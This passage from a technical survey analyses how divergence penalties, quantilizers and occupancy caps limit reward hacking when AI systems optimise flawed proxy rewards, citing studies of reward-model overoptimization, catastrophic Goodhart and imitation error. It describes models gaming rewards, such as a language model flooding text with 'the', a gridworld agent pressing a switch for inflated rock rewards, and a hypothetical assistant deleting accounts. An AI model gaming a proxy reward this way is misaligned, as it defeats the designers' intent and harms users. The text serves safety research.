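Vanessa Kosoy's version keeps the human base policy and puts the ratio cap on occupancy. It assumes a finite Markov decision process, which means a finite set of states and actions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, with known probabilities. The hidden penalty is never negative and depends only on the state. If its discounted average under the base policy is at most k, the guaranteed performance of π is

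E_π[r] − k × (largest value of d_π(s)/d_b(s)),

where d_π(s) and d_b(s) are the shares of discounted time that the two policies spend in state s. The worst case is a penalty concentrated entirely on the state whose share has grown most. Kosoy calls a policy that maximises this guarantee "quantilal". The formula is the earlier guarantee for quantilizers, E_π[U] − k/q, with states in place of actions. In the account example, π spends about 5,000 times as much time with the account deleted as the base policy does, so the hidden loss could be 5,000k. To keep the ratio to 100, π could delete the account with a probability of only about one in 10,000 per message.

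The best policy needs no memory of earlier states, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to choose at random. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows how to find it by linear programming, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. The unknowns are the share of time spent on each action in each state, plus the guaranteed value. The constraints make the shares consistent with how the environment moves between states, forbid any state that the base policy never visits, and apply the worst-case penalty to every other state. The five-by-five grid needs 126 unknowns.

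Kosoy's guarantee still assumes that penalties add up over time, so it covers a harmful pattern only if the state records that pattern. For the voucher problem, the state only needs to include the number of vouchers issued so far that day. The base policy then almost never reaches a state with 100 or more, and the cap keeps π out of those states too. To cover Taylor's trading example, the state would have to record every trade, which would take more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states. A language model has a similar problem, because its state is the whole text so far.

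## Small divergence and a wrong reward

A designer who limits the complaints assistant's drift can calculate how much more often it could delete an account, but the limit alone does not show whether the assistant serves customers better. If ratings measure good service only in part, some of the drift will improve the service and some will come from exploiting errors in the ratings. How much customers gain depends on how large those errors can be and how they relate to service quality.

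### The rise and fall of true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a language model drifts from its base policy. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised language models against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

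Under both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of KL(π‖b), the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in gold score over the base policy, and α and β take different values for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). Past the peak, the formulas bring the gold score back to the base policy's level at 4 times the peak's KL for best-of-n and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

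The KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the proxy model and the optimisation method. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so in reinforcement learning the gold score peaked at a larger KL and reached a higher value. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. The size of the language model mattered less, as models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

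One example used a 12-million-parameter proxy to choose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". Of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge (0.90 against 0.23) but a lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). Results for single questions are erratic, though. Of 30,000 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was about a pothole, and its gold score was higher than the sponge's.

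Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, so its effect on true reward was much like that of stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random noise in the proxy can explain why true reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it falls. If the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed, true reward rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in proxy reward. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops being useful. Their experiment also leaves out any difference between the gold model and what people want.

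### What later studies changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4's judgements as the true reward, the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in the square root of KL fit about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in true reward and may have made it worse.

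A larger revision concerns the amount of preference data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that in a simplified model no policy can gain more true reward than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The part with K is the earlier square-root bound. The part with M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy knows nothing about the quality of any others. About 2pM of those responses suit the prompt, and the best of m normally distributed rewards is on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean.

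With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, increasing the KL budget beyond 8.7 nats cannot raise the bound further. Ten times as much data would move that threshold by only 2.3 nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each amount of data, they found the n at which best-of-n earned the most true reward. With the smallest proxy, a formula linear in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, but one linear in ln M explained 99.0%. With noise-free labels, the difference between the two fits was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. Under either formula, each doubling of the data adds little.

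The theorem explains why gains stop growing, but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues show that the bound is nearly attainable by using an ideal proxy, which equals the expected true reward given the comparisons. Optimising this proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average, so the decline in experiments must come from reward models that fall short of the ideal.

### Errors with heavy tails

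*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how badly optimising a wrong reward can go when the policy stays very close to the base policy. The paper writes the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, as it does for financial returns. If U is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any target reward and any positive limit on KL divergence from the base policy, some policy within that limit has a mean proxy reward at least as high as the target.

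To construct such a policy, choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, multiplying all of their probabilities by the same factor, and scale the rest down to make room. The responses above t then contribute at least (c/t) × t = c to the average reward. If G(t) is the base policy's probability of scoring above t, the KL is approximately

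(c/t) ln[(c/t)/G(t)].

For a heavy tail, ln(1/G(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the KL shrinks towards zero as t rises. The contribution to the reward stays at least c, and c can be arbitrarily large.

The table gives the KL for c = 10 with a heavy tail, G(t) = 1/t³, and an exponential tail, G(t) = exp(−t). In every row, average reward rises by about 15 for the heavy tail and about 10 for the exponential tail.

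| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 nats | 10.0 nats |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 nats | 10.0 nats |

With a normal distribution, the KL would increase with t, so aiming for more extreme scores would cost more.

If the true value V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is close to zero has nearly the same average V as the base policy. If the error in the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, the average proxy reward can therefore grow without limit while the average V barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

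The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. A heavy-tailed reward has no tilted policy, so the outcome depends on the training process. Reaching extreme scores takes almost no KL divergence, so a policy could in principle use the rest of the allowed divergence to increase true value, but the training objective would do little to encourage this.

In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter language model with PPO and added to its reward a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. The model ended up writing text full of "the", and its proxy reward exceeded a billion. Clipping the reward would have prevented this.

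#### When the error is harmless

Optimisation can succeed if V and X are independent under the base policy and their tails are light enough for the tilted policy to exist at every β. Because exp(U/β) equals exp(V/β) × exp(X/β), tilting by the proxy then changes the distribution of V exactly as tilting by V would. As β falls, the average true value rises towards its maximum, or without limit if V has no maximum. The error's only effect is that some of the KL goes into raising X instead of V. If V and X are normal with equal variances, half of the KL goes into raising X, and the average of V rises 71% as much as it would under a perfect reward at the same KL.

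This argument relies heavily on the error being independent of V. Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every value of V. But nearly all the highest proxy scores come from large errors on responses with V between −1 and 1, so selecting for ever higher scores raises the average V only to 1. Kwa and colleagues give this limit as 0, but it is 1 because selection favours higher V even within that range. With an independent normal error, the average V would rise without limit.

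Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling are also vulnerable to heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that if X is independent of V and has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V of responses scoring above t approaches the base policy's average as t rises. A quantilizer with a tiny q would therefore keep its ratio cap, but its average V would be almost the same as the base policy's.

They also simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 draws, giving the true value V twice the standard deviation of the error in most cases. V rose steadily with normal errors, but with lognormal or Student-t errors it usually started to decline at around 100 or 1,000 draws.

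#### Tests on real reward models

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from the chatbot Llama 2 were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens was harder to classify. Samples of this size reveal little about events rarer than one in tens of thousands, so they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores.

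The best sequence scored 2.2377, but Llama's log probability for it was −1,339.7. A policy that outputs this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama has a KL divergence from Llama of about 0.01 × (1,339.7 + ln 0.01), or 13.35 nats. Kwa and colleagues report that this policy gains 0.02571 in average reward, but the expression they print, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.0190. Their figure would be correct if Llama's average reward were −0.3329, so they may have lost a minus sign.

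The gain is tiny either way. With normally distributed rewards, a divergence of 13.35 nats could raise the average by more than five standard deviations. Such an improbable sequence would need a score of about 13,000 to raise the average reward by one point with a divergence of 0.1 nats.

The search did not cover every possible sequence, but the results suggest that these reward models have light tails. If their errors were also independent of true value, more optimisation would always help. Gao and colleagues observed the opposite in their models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that error and true value are related, though they say OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

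### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, revised 2025) replaces independence with the weaker assumption that the proxy and true rewards have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Elsewhere the two can differ by any amount. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when people drive normally, but an optimiser exploits it by blocking the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway can go faster.

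Let Δ_true and Δ_proxy be the changes in average reward from the base policy to π, and let σ_true and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. If π visits only states and actions that the base policy also visits, then

Δ_true/σ_true ≥ (1/r) { Δ_proxy/σ_proxy − √[(1 − r²) χ²] },

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures, the shares of time they spend on each state and action.

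The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − r². The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that moving from the base policy to π can change the average of a quantity with variance v by at most √(vχ²). The remainder can therefore account for at most √[(1 − r²)χ²] of the proxy's gain, and the true reward must account for the rest.

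The guarantee can require a very strong correlation. The table applies the guarantee to a quantilizer that makes a single choice using a normally distributed proxy.

| Fraction kept, q | Proxy gain, standard deviations | χ² | Correlation needed to guarantee any true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 9 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 99 | 0.96 |

For a single choice, a small enough shift towards higher proxy reward can guarantee some improvement at any positive correlation, but this is not always possible when the policy faces several situations. The complaints assistant can't choose its customers, so if ratings and true satisfaction are correlated mainly because some customers are easier to please, it may not be able to use that correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation r between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which a better policy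 exists but the guarantee is never positive.

The bound also shows why chi-squared divergence limits proxy gains better than KL does when rewards are heavy-tailed. If the proxy has finite variance, no policy can gain more than σ_proxy √χ² in expected proxy reward. The heavy-tailed construction with t = 1,000 has a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

#### Results in five environments

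The theorem gives a reason to maximise the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − r²). Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with others in five simulated environments, estimating the occupancy divergences with a neural network trained to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty weight for each method.

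| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | RLHF | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, state occupancy | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
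| Chi-squared, state occupancy | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL, state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every optimised policy did much worse than the base policy. Penalties on actions prevented this, but in the pandemic and glucose simulations only penalties on occupancy brought a real improvement over the base policy. The choice between chi-squared and KL mattered less. KL did best in the pandemic simulation, and the two were close in the RLHF task, where occupancy and action penalties are equivalent because each answer is a single action.

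The table shows what each method can achieve with a well-chosen weight, but choosing the best weight requires knowing the true reward. The theorem's formula for λ has the same problem because it depends on r. A designer could estimate r by having people carefully rate a sample of the base policy's behaviour.

#### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* proposes a similar remedy for training on a fixed set of human preferences. Its method, chi-squared preference optimisation, changes one line of DPO so that training penalises chi-squared divergence.

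The effect is easiest to see when the reward is known. If we subtract (β/2)χ² from the average reward, the best policy sets each density ratio to

π(a)/b(a) = 1 + [r(a) − E_b[r]]/β,

provided that none of these values is negative. The ratio now grows in proportion to the reward instead of exponentially. At β = 0.2, overestimating a rare response's reward by 1 adds about 5 to its density ratio, whereas an exponential tilt would multiply the ratio by 148.

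The method comes with a guarantee on how much preference data it needs. The amount depends on how well the data cover the one policy the designer wants to match, and the data need not cover every policy that training might produce. This protects against errors from having too few comparisons, but more data will not help if people consistently prefer the wrong answers.

### When no penalty weight works

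A penalty has to be strong enough to prevent exploitation and weak enough to allow improvement. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, used four small gridworlds to test whether any penalty weight does both. For each gridworld, they trained a safe policy in a version without the exploit, a hacking policy on the faulty reward, and an intended policy on the true reward. They scored all three by observed reward minus λ times the occupancy divergence from the safe policy, and checked whether any positive λ ranked the intended policy first.

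Let J_S, J_I and J_H be the observed rewards of the safe, intended and hacking policies, and let D_I and D_H be the divergences of the intended and hacking policies from the safe one. The intended policy beats the safe policy if

λ < (J_I − J_S)/D_I.

If the hacking policy is further from the safe one than the intended policy is, the intended policy beats it when

λ > (J_H − J_I)/(D_H − D_I).

A value of λ can satisfy both conditions only if the intended policy gains more observed reward per unit of divergence than the hacking policy does. Suppose the intended policy gains 10 at a divergence of 2, and the hacking policy gains 30 at a divergence of 4. Then λ would have to be both below 5 and above 10, which is impossible. If the hacking policy's divergence were 8, any λ between 3.3 and 5 would work. If its divergence were below 2, no λ would work, because the hacking policy would have both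 the higher reward and the smaller penalty.

The table gives the percentage of ten training runs in which a suitable λ existed. Opryshko and colleagues randomised the policies in two ways. Softmax policies choose better-rated actions more often, while ε-greedy policies make a random move 5% of the time and otherwise take the best-rated action.

| Policies | Penalty | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
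|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

In Absent Supervisor, the agent should always avoid a shortcut, but taking it lowers the agent's reward only when a supervisor is present. The supervisor is always present in the safe version, so the safe policy has already learned to avoid the shortcut and is probably close to the intended policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, the agent should collect diamonds, which earn 1 point per step, but it can press a switch that makes rocks earn 10. The exploit earns so much reward that a penalty large enough to deter it also prevents the intended improvement.

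The exact percentages are not very reliable, since changing how the policies were randomised moved the Box Moving figure from 0% to 60%. The test also compares only three policies, while a real optimiser could find a fourth that improves on the safe policy without reaching the intended one. The results are therefore compatible with the correlated-proxy theorem, which protects against doing worse than the base policy but does not guarantee finding the best one. However, they show that occupancy penalties can fail when the desired behaviour is far from the base policy and a high-reward exploit is close to it.

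Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering the agent's experiences instead of penalising distance. Before learning from a new experience, the agent predicts how its policy would develop with and without it, and discards the experience if learning from it would lead to a worse policy under its current estimate of reward. In the four gridworlds and three simulated robot tasks, this came close to training on the true reward. However, the agent first needs examples free of the exploit, and the method cannot correct a reward that is wrong from the start. In CoastRunners, for example, an agent that had already learned to value the boosts would keep circling to collect them.

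## When the base policy is a model learned from human demonstrations

The limits on how often the complaints assistant can delete accounts all depend on the base policy's rate of one in a million. Suppose the base policy is a model trained to imitate staff who never delete accounts. The one-in-a-million rate is then an error in the model. A KL budget of 4.6 nats still lets the optimised policy raise it to 38%, the same limit as if the staff really did delete accounts at the base rate.

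### Splitting the divergence from people

For any action, ln(π/h) equals ln(π/b) plus ln(b/h). Averaging over the actions that π takes gives

KL(π‖h) = KL(π‖b) + E_π[ln(b/h)].

A KL penalty or budget controls the first term. The second term is the log ratio of the imitator's probability to the human probability, averaged over the actions that the optimised policy π chooses. It is large if π often takes actions that the imitator is much more likely to take than people are.

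Suppose the staff delete one account in a billion, while the imitator deletes one in a million. The imitator's divergence from the staff, KL(b‖h), is only 0.000006 nats, because it still deletes accounts very rarely. The optimised policy deletes the account in 38% of cases, so the second term rises to 0.38 × ln 1,000, or 2.6 nats. Adding this to the policy's divergence from the imitator, 4.6 nats, gives a divergence from the staff of 7.2 nats.

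The imitator's errors are probably related to the proxy reward. When an action scores well and people still never take it, they often have a reason to avoid it that the proxy reward leaves out. If the errors were unrelated to the proxy reward, optimisation would not favour the actions whose probability the imitator overestimates, and the second term would usually stay small.

### Two small divergences and an infinite one

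Cohen and colleagues use a two-action example to prove that small values of KL(π‖b) and KL(h‖b) place no limit on KL(π‖h). Choose any ε between 0 and 1. Let the staff never delete an account, let the imitator delete one with probability ε/2, and let π be identical to the imitator. Then

- KL(π‖b) = 0
- KL(h‖b) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is less than ε
- KL(π‖h) is infinite, because π sometimes does something that people never do.

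The infinite value does not in itself mean that π is dangerous. If ε is two in a million, π deletes one account in a million. But with the same imitator, the optimised policy that deletes 38% of accounts is also within its budget. This happens even though the imitator is almost perfect by the measure used to train it, with a KL(h‖b) of only a millionth of a nat.

### What would be enough

A cap on the imitator's excess would restore the guarantee. If b(a) is at most C times h(a) for every action, a quantilizer satisfies

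π(a) ≤ (C/q) h(a),

and any policy satisfies KL(π‖h) ≤ KL(π‖b) + ln C. The two caps multiply, so their logarithms add. With q = 0.01 and C = 2, no action becomes more than 200 times as likely as it is among people.

The imitator's overestimates also multiply over a sequence. If it overestimates each token's probability by at most 1%, it could overestimate the probability of a 500-token answer by a factor of about 145. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then make that answer about 14,500 times as likely as it is among people.

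Designers also cannot confirm such a cap from demonstrations, because they would need a lower limit on h(a) for every action the imitator might take. A record of a million complaints without a deletion is compatible with a true deletion rate of zero. If people never take an action, the cap holds only if the imitator gives that action a probability of exactly zero.

If π obeys a ratio cap, a small KL(b‖h) would also be enough. The optimised policy can then give the imitator's overestimates at most 1/q times as much weight as the imitator does, which leads to

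E_π[ln(b/h)] ≤ (1/q) [KL(b‖h) + √(KL(b‖h)/2)].

The bound includes a square root because underestimates lower KL(b‖h) and can offset the effect of overestimates. If KL(b‖h) is one millionth of a nat and q = 0.01, the bound is 0.07 nats.

Designers cannot use demonstrations to train for a small KL(b‖h). As *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) notes, a learner cannot calculate the divergence from its own policy to the expert's without access to the expert's policy, but it can use demonstrations to evaluate the divergence in the other direction. Liu and colleagues study learning in the harder direction, but their teacher reports the probability it gives to each action. Another language model can do this, but a member of staff can't say whether they would delete an account once in a million cases or once in a billion.

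### How optimisation amplifies a small error

Suppose the total variation between the imitator and the human distribution is at most ε. Then b(A) is at most h(A) + ε for any set of actions A, and a quantilizer satisfies

π(A) ≤ [h(A) + ε]/q.

The table gives the highest possible probability of an action that people never take, under a quantilizer with q = 0.01 and under a policy with a KL budget of ln 100.

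| Total variation error, ε | Quantilizer | KL budget of 4.6 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 10% | 75% |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 57% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01% | 38% |

In the worst case, an error of 0.001 can let the quantilizer take a forbidden action one time in ten. This happens when the whole error falls on that one action and the proxy reward favours it. An error this small would be excellent for most purposes, since every probability is correct to within a tenth of a percentage point.

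Carey's guarantee weakens in the same way. If people's hidden costs average at most k and no single cost exceeds c, the imitator's hidden costs can average up to k + εc. The quantilizer's possible loss then rises from k/q to (k + εc)/q. With a largest cost of a million units, ε = 0.001 and q = 0.01, the imitator's error adds 100,000 units to the possible loss. Without a limit on the largest cost, there is no guarantee. The original theorem holds without that limit because it assumes that people take very costly actions very rarely.

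### What prediction training controls

Training on demonstrations lowers KL(h‖b), which only lightly penalises behaviour that people don't show, even when there is a lot of it. An imitator that copies people perfectly half the time and otherwise does something no person would do has a KL(h‖b) of ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If each action is a 500-token answer, that averages 0.0014 nats per token.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, study a related measure, the coverage profile. For a number N, it is

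Cov_N = the probability, under h, that h(a)/b(a) is at least N.

This is the share of human behaviour that the imitator makes at least N times too rare. KL(h‖b) is the average of ln(h/b) over human behaviour, while the coverage profile describes how often that logarithm is large. The two are linked by the bound

Cov_N ≤ KL(h‖b)/ln(N/e), for N above e.

Chen and colleagues study coverage because best-of-n sampling can find a good answer only if the base model produces one often enough. They show that coverage can be good even when KL(h‖b) is large. In one simple family of models, any method that picks a member of the family can have a KL(h‖b) of at least H/(4m), with probability at least a quarter, after training on m sequences of H tokens. For 500-token answers and 1,000 examples, this bound is 0.125 nats. The bound grows in proportion to length, but coverage need not get worse. In their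 experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the final KL grew with sequence length but the coverage profile did not, and coverage predicted the success of best-of-n better than KL did when n was large.

Behaviour missing from the training data explains much of the difference. If people do something in one case in 10,000 and it never appears in the data, a model fitted by maximum likelihood may give it a probability of zero. KL(h‖b) is then infinite, even though the model misses only 0.01% of human behaviour.

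Like the training loss, coverage doesn't limit drift, because it can be good even when the imitator often does things no human would do. The imitator that does something inhuman half the time makes every human action half as likely as it should be, so Cov_N is zero for every N above 2. A safety guarantee would instead need a limit on how often π takes actions for which b/h is large.

Chen and colleagues stress that, in general, neither KL(h‖b) nor the coverage profile can be estimated without knowing the probabilities under h, but the average training loss does give an upper bound on KL(h‖b). No finite set of demonstrations can give a comparable bound on KL(b‖h), because any action missing from the demonstrations might have probability zero under h.

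### Guarantees from a finite number of demonstrations

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that behaviour cloning, the standard method of fitting an imitator to recorded actions, can make KL(h‖b) small. With N recorded episodes of H steps, S possible states and A possible actions, the divergence over a whole episode is at most about SAH/N, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof requires the imitator to give every action some minimum probability.

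In the simplest case, the imitator meets this requirement by adding one to every count:

b(a) = (times people took a in this state + 1)/(visits to this state + A).

If a state has ten possible actions and 990 recorded visits, add-one smoothing gives an action nobody took a probability of 1/1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to 10%. Designers would need almost a million recorded visits to that one state to bring the imitator's probability down to one in a million. The smoothing that keeps KL(h‖b) finite therefore also gives untried actions excess probability that an optimiser can exploit.

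*Demonstration-Regularized RL* also gives a guarantee for the policy obtained by maximising reward with a KL penalty towards this imitator. If training reaches the exact optimum, the policy's average reward is at least the demonstrators' average minus β KL(h‖b). This holds because the human policy is one of the candidates, and its penalised score is its average reward minus β KL(h‖b). The optimal policy's penalised score must be at least as high, and its average reward is no lower than that score because the penalty is never negative. A small KL(h‖b) means that acting like the demonstrators incurs little penalty, but the optimal policy may still act differently. The guarantee is useful when the reward is correct, but if the reward is a faulty proxy, it applies only to the proxy.

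#### A bound on actions that people never take

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, give a bound that says more about inhuman actions. It uses the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = Σ [√b(a) − √h(a)]²,

where a is now a whole episode. Suppose designers choose the imitator from a finite set of candidate policies that includes the human policy. With n recorded episodes, the policy that fits best satisfies

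D² ≤ 2 ln(number of candidates/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound does not depend directly on the length of the episodes. Foster and colleagues use Hellinger distance instead of KL because the logarithmic training loss has no upper limit, whereas each term in D² is always finite.

If A is a set of episodes that people never produce, the terms for A in D² add up to b(A), so b(A) ≤ D². With a million candidates and δ = 1%, about 37,000 demonstrations limit b(A) to 0.001, and 37 million limit it to one in a million. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then produce an episode in A at most 10% of the time in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Converting the same result into a bound on total variation gives a looser guarantee, ε ≤ D, which would require 37 million demonstrations to reach ε = 0.001.

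A million candidates is very few for a neural network, however. A small network with a million 16-bit parameters has about 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and the same formula would require about 22 billion episodes to limit b(A) to 0.001. Chen and colleagues note that bounds based on the size of a model class are conservative for modern networks, so the true requirement may be far lower, but nobody can calculate it from the theory.

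The bound also assumes that one of the candidate models matches human behaviour exactly. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the best candidate has a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the true distribution, next-token prediction can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²H, where H is the sequence length. For 500-token answers, the squared distance could be hundreds of times larger than necessary. They prove that any training objective that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case. A method that avoids it exists in theory but is impractical to compute.

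### Surplus probability from error-free data

Language models provide evidence that the surplus occurs in practice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) considers a model trained on error-free text, so that h gives every false statement a probability of zero. The paper shows that a model able to avoid producing false statements could also be used to recognise them, by checking whether its probability for a statement exceeds a threshold. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated and there are many more possible errors than valid statements, its error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which this test misclassifies statements.

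Some facts follow no pattern, so the test must fail on them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the base model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know" or by only repeating its training text, but it would then model human writing poorly.

An imitator with no information about someone's birthday might assign each date a probability of about 1/365. If the proxy reward favoured one wrong date, a policy that always answered with that date would have a KL divergence from the imitator of only ln 365, or about 5.9 nats.

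More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) prove that a model that gives any probability to statements outside its training data will hallucinate with high probability, and that more data alone cannot eliminate this. They call that probability the model's innovation rate, and they define a hallucination as any statement that the source never produces, which corresponds closely to an action that people never take.

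The proof by Kalai and colleagues assumes that valid statements are a tiny share of all possible ones, and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be valid. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for behaviour that follows a rule. For example, they note that language models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns the models can learn. How well an imitator avoids deleting accounts may depend on whether it learns a general pattern from the data, such as avoiding irreversible steps, or merely sees no deletions there.

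A developer could try to remove the surplus before optimisation by setting small probabilities to zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) treats a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a smoothing distribution that spreads some probability over other words. Truncating too little leaves poor continuations, and truncating too much loses some of the variety of human text. After truncation, no policy with a finite KL(π‖b) could take the removed actions. But a threshold that removes account deletions also removes anything useful that the staff do equally rarely. It may also miss harmful sequences made of ordinary words. Twenty words that each have a probability of 50% form a sequence with a probability of about one in a million, and no reasonable threshold on single words would remove it.

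### When the imitator is too certain

An imitator can also give too little probability to actions outside its data. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found this problem in robot control, where actions are continuous. The imitator in such tasks is often a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for each situation and draws the action from the corresponding normal distribution. They found that the variance collapsed towards zero in unfamiliar situations, where it should be large because the data contain little information about what an expert would do. In a task where a robot hand opens a door, the variance was small near the expert's recorded movements and even smaller away from them.

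For two normal distributions, with means μ and μ_b and standard deviations σ and σ_b,

KL(π‖b) = ln(σ_b/σ) + [σ² + (μ − μ_b)²]/(2σ_b²) − ½.

Suppose π has a standard deviation of 0.1 and its mean is 0.5 away from the imitator's. If the imitator's standard deviation, σ_b, is 0.5, the divergence is 1.6 nats. The divergence rises to 12.5 nats when σ_b is 0.1, and to about 1,300 when σ_b is 0.01. The penalty's effect on each training step grows in proportion to 1/σ_b², so training becomes slow and unstable as σ_b shrinks.

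The huge penalty holds π near the imitator's mean in situations where that mean is a poor guess, so it does not keep the system close to people. Setting a minimum variance prevents the divergence from exploding, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards the same mean. Rudner and colleagues instead used a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance increases with distance from the data. The resulting policies learned faster and performed much better on several walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

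They wanted to learn efficiently from a reward they trusted, so it made sense to weaken the penalty where the demonstrations were uninformative. If the reward is faulty, the same change gives the optimiser the most freedom where designers know least about human behaviour. An overconfident imitator keeps the policy close to a guess about what people would do, while a well-calibrated one permits many actions that people might never take. The identity at the start of this section covers both cases, because ln(b/h) can be large wherever b is wrong, whether b concentrates its probability or spreads it out.

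### Which people, and in which situations

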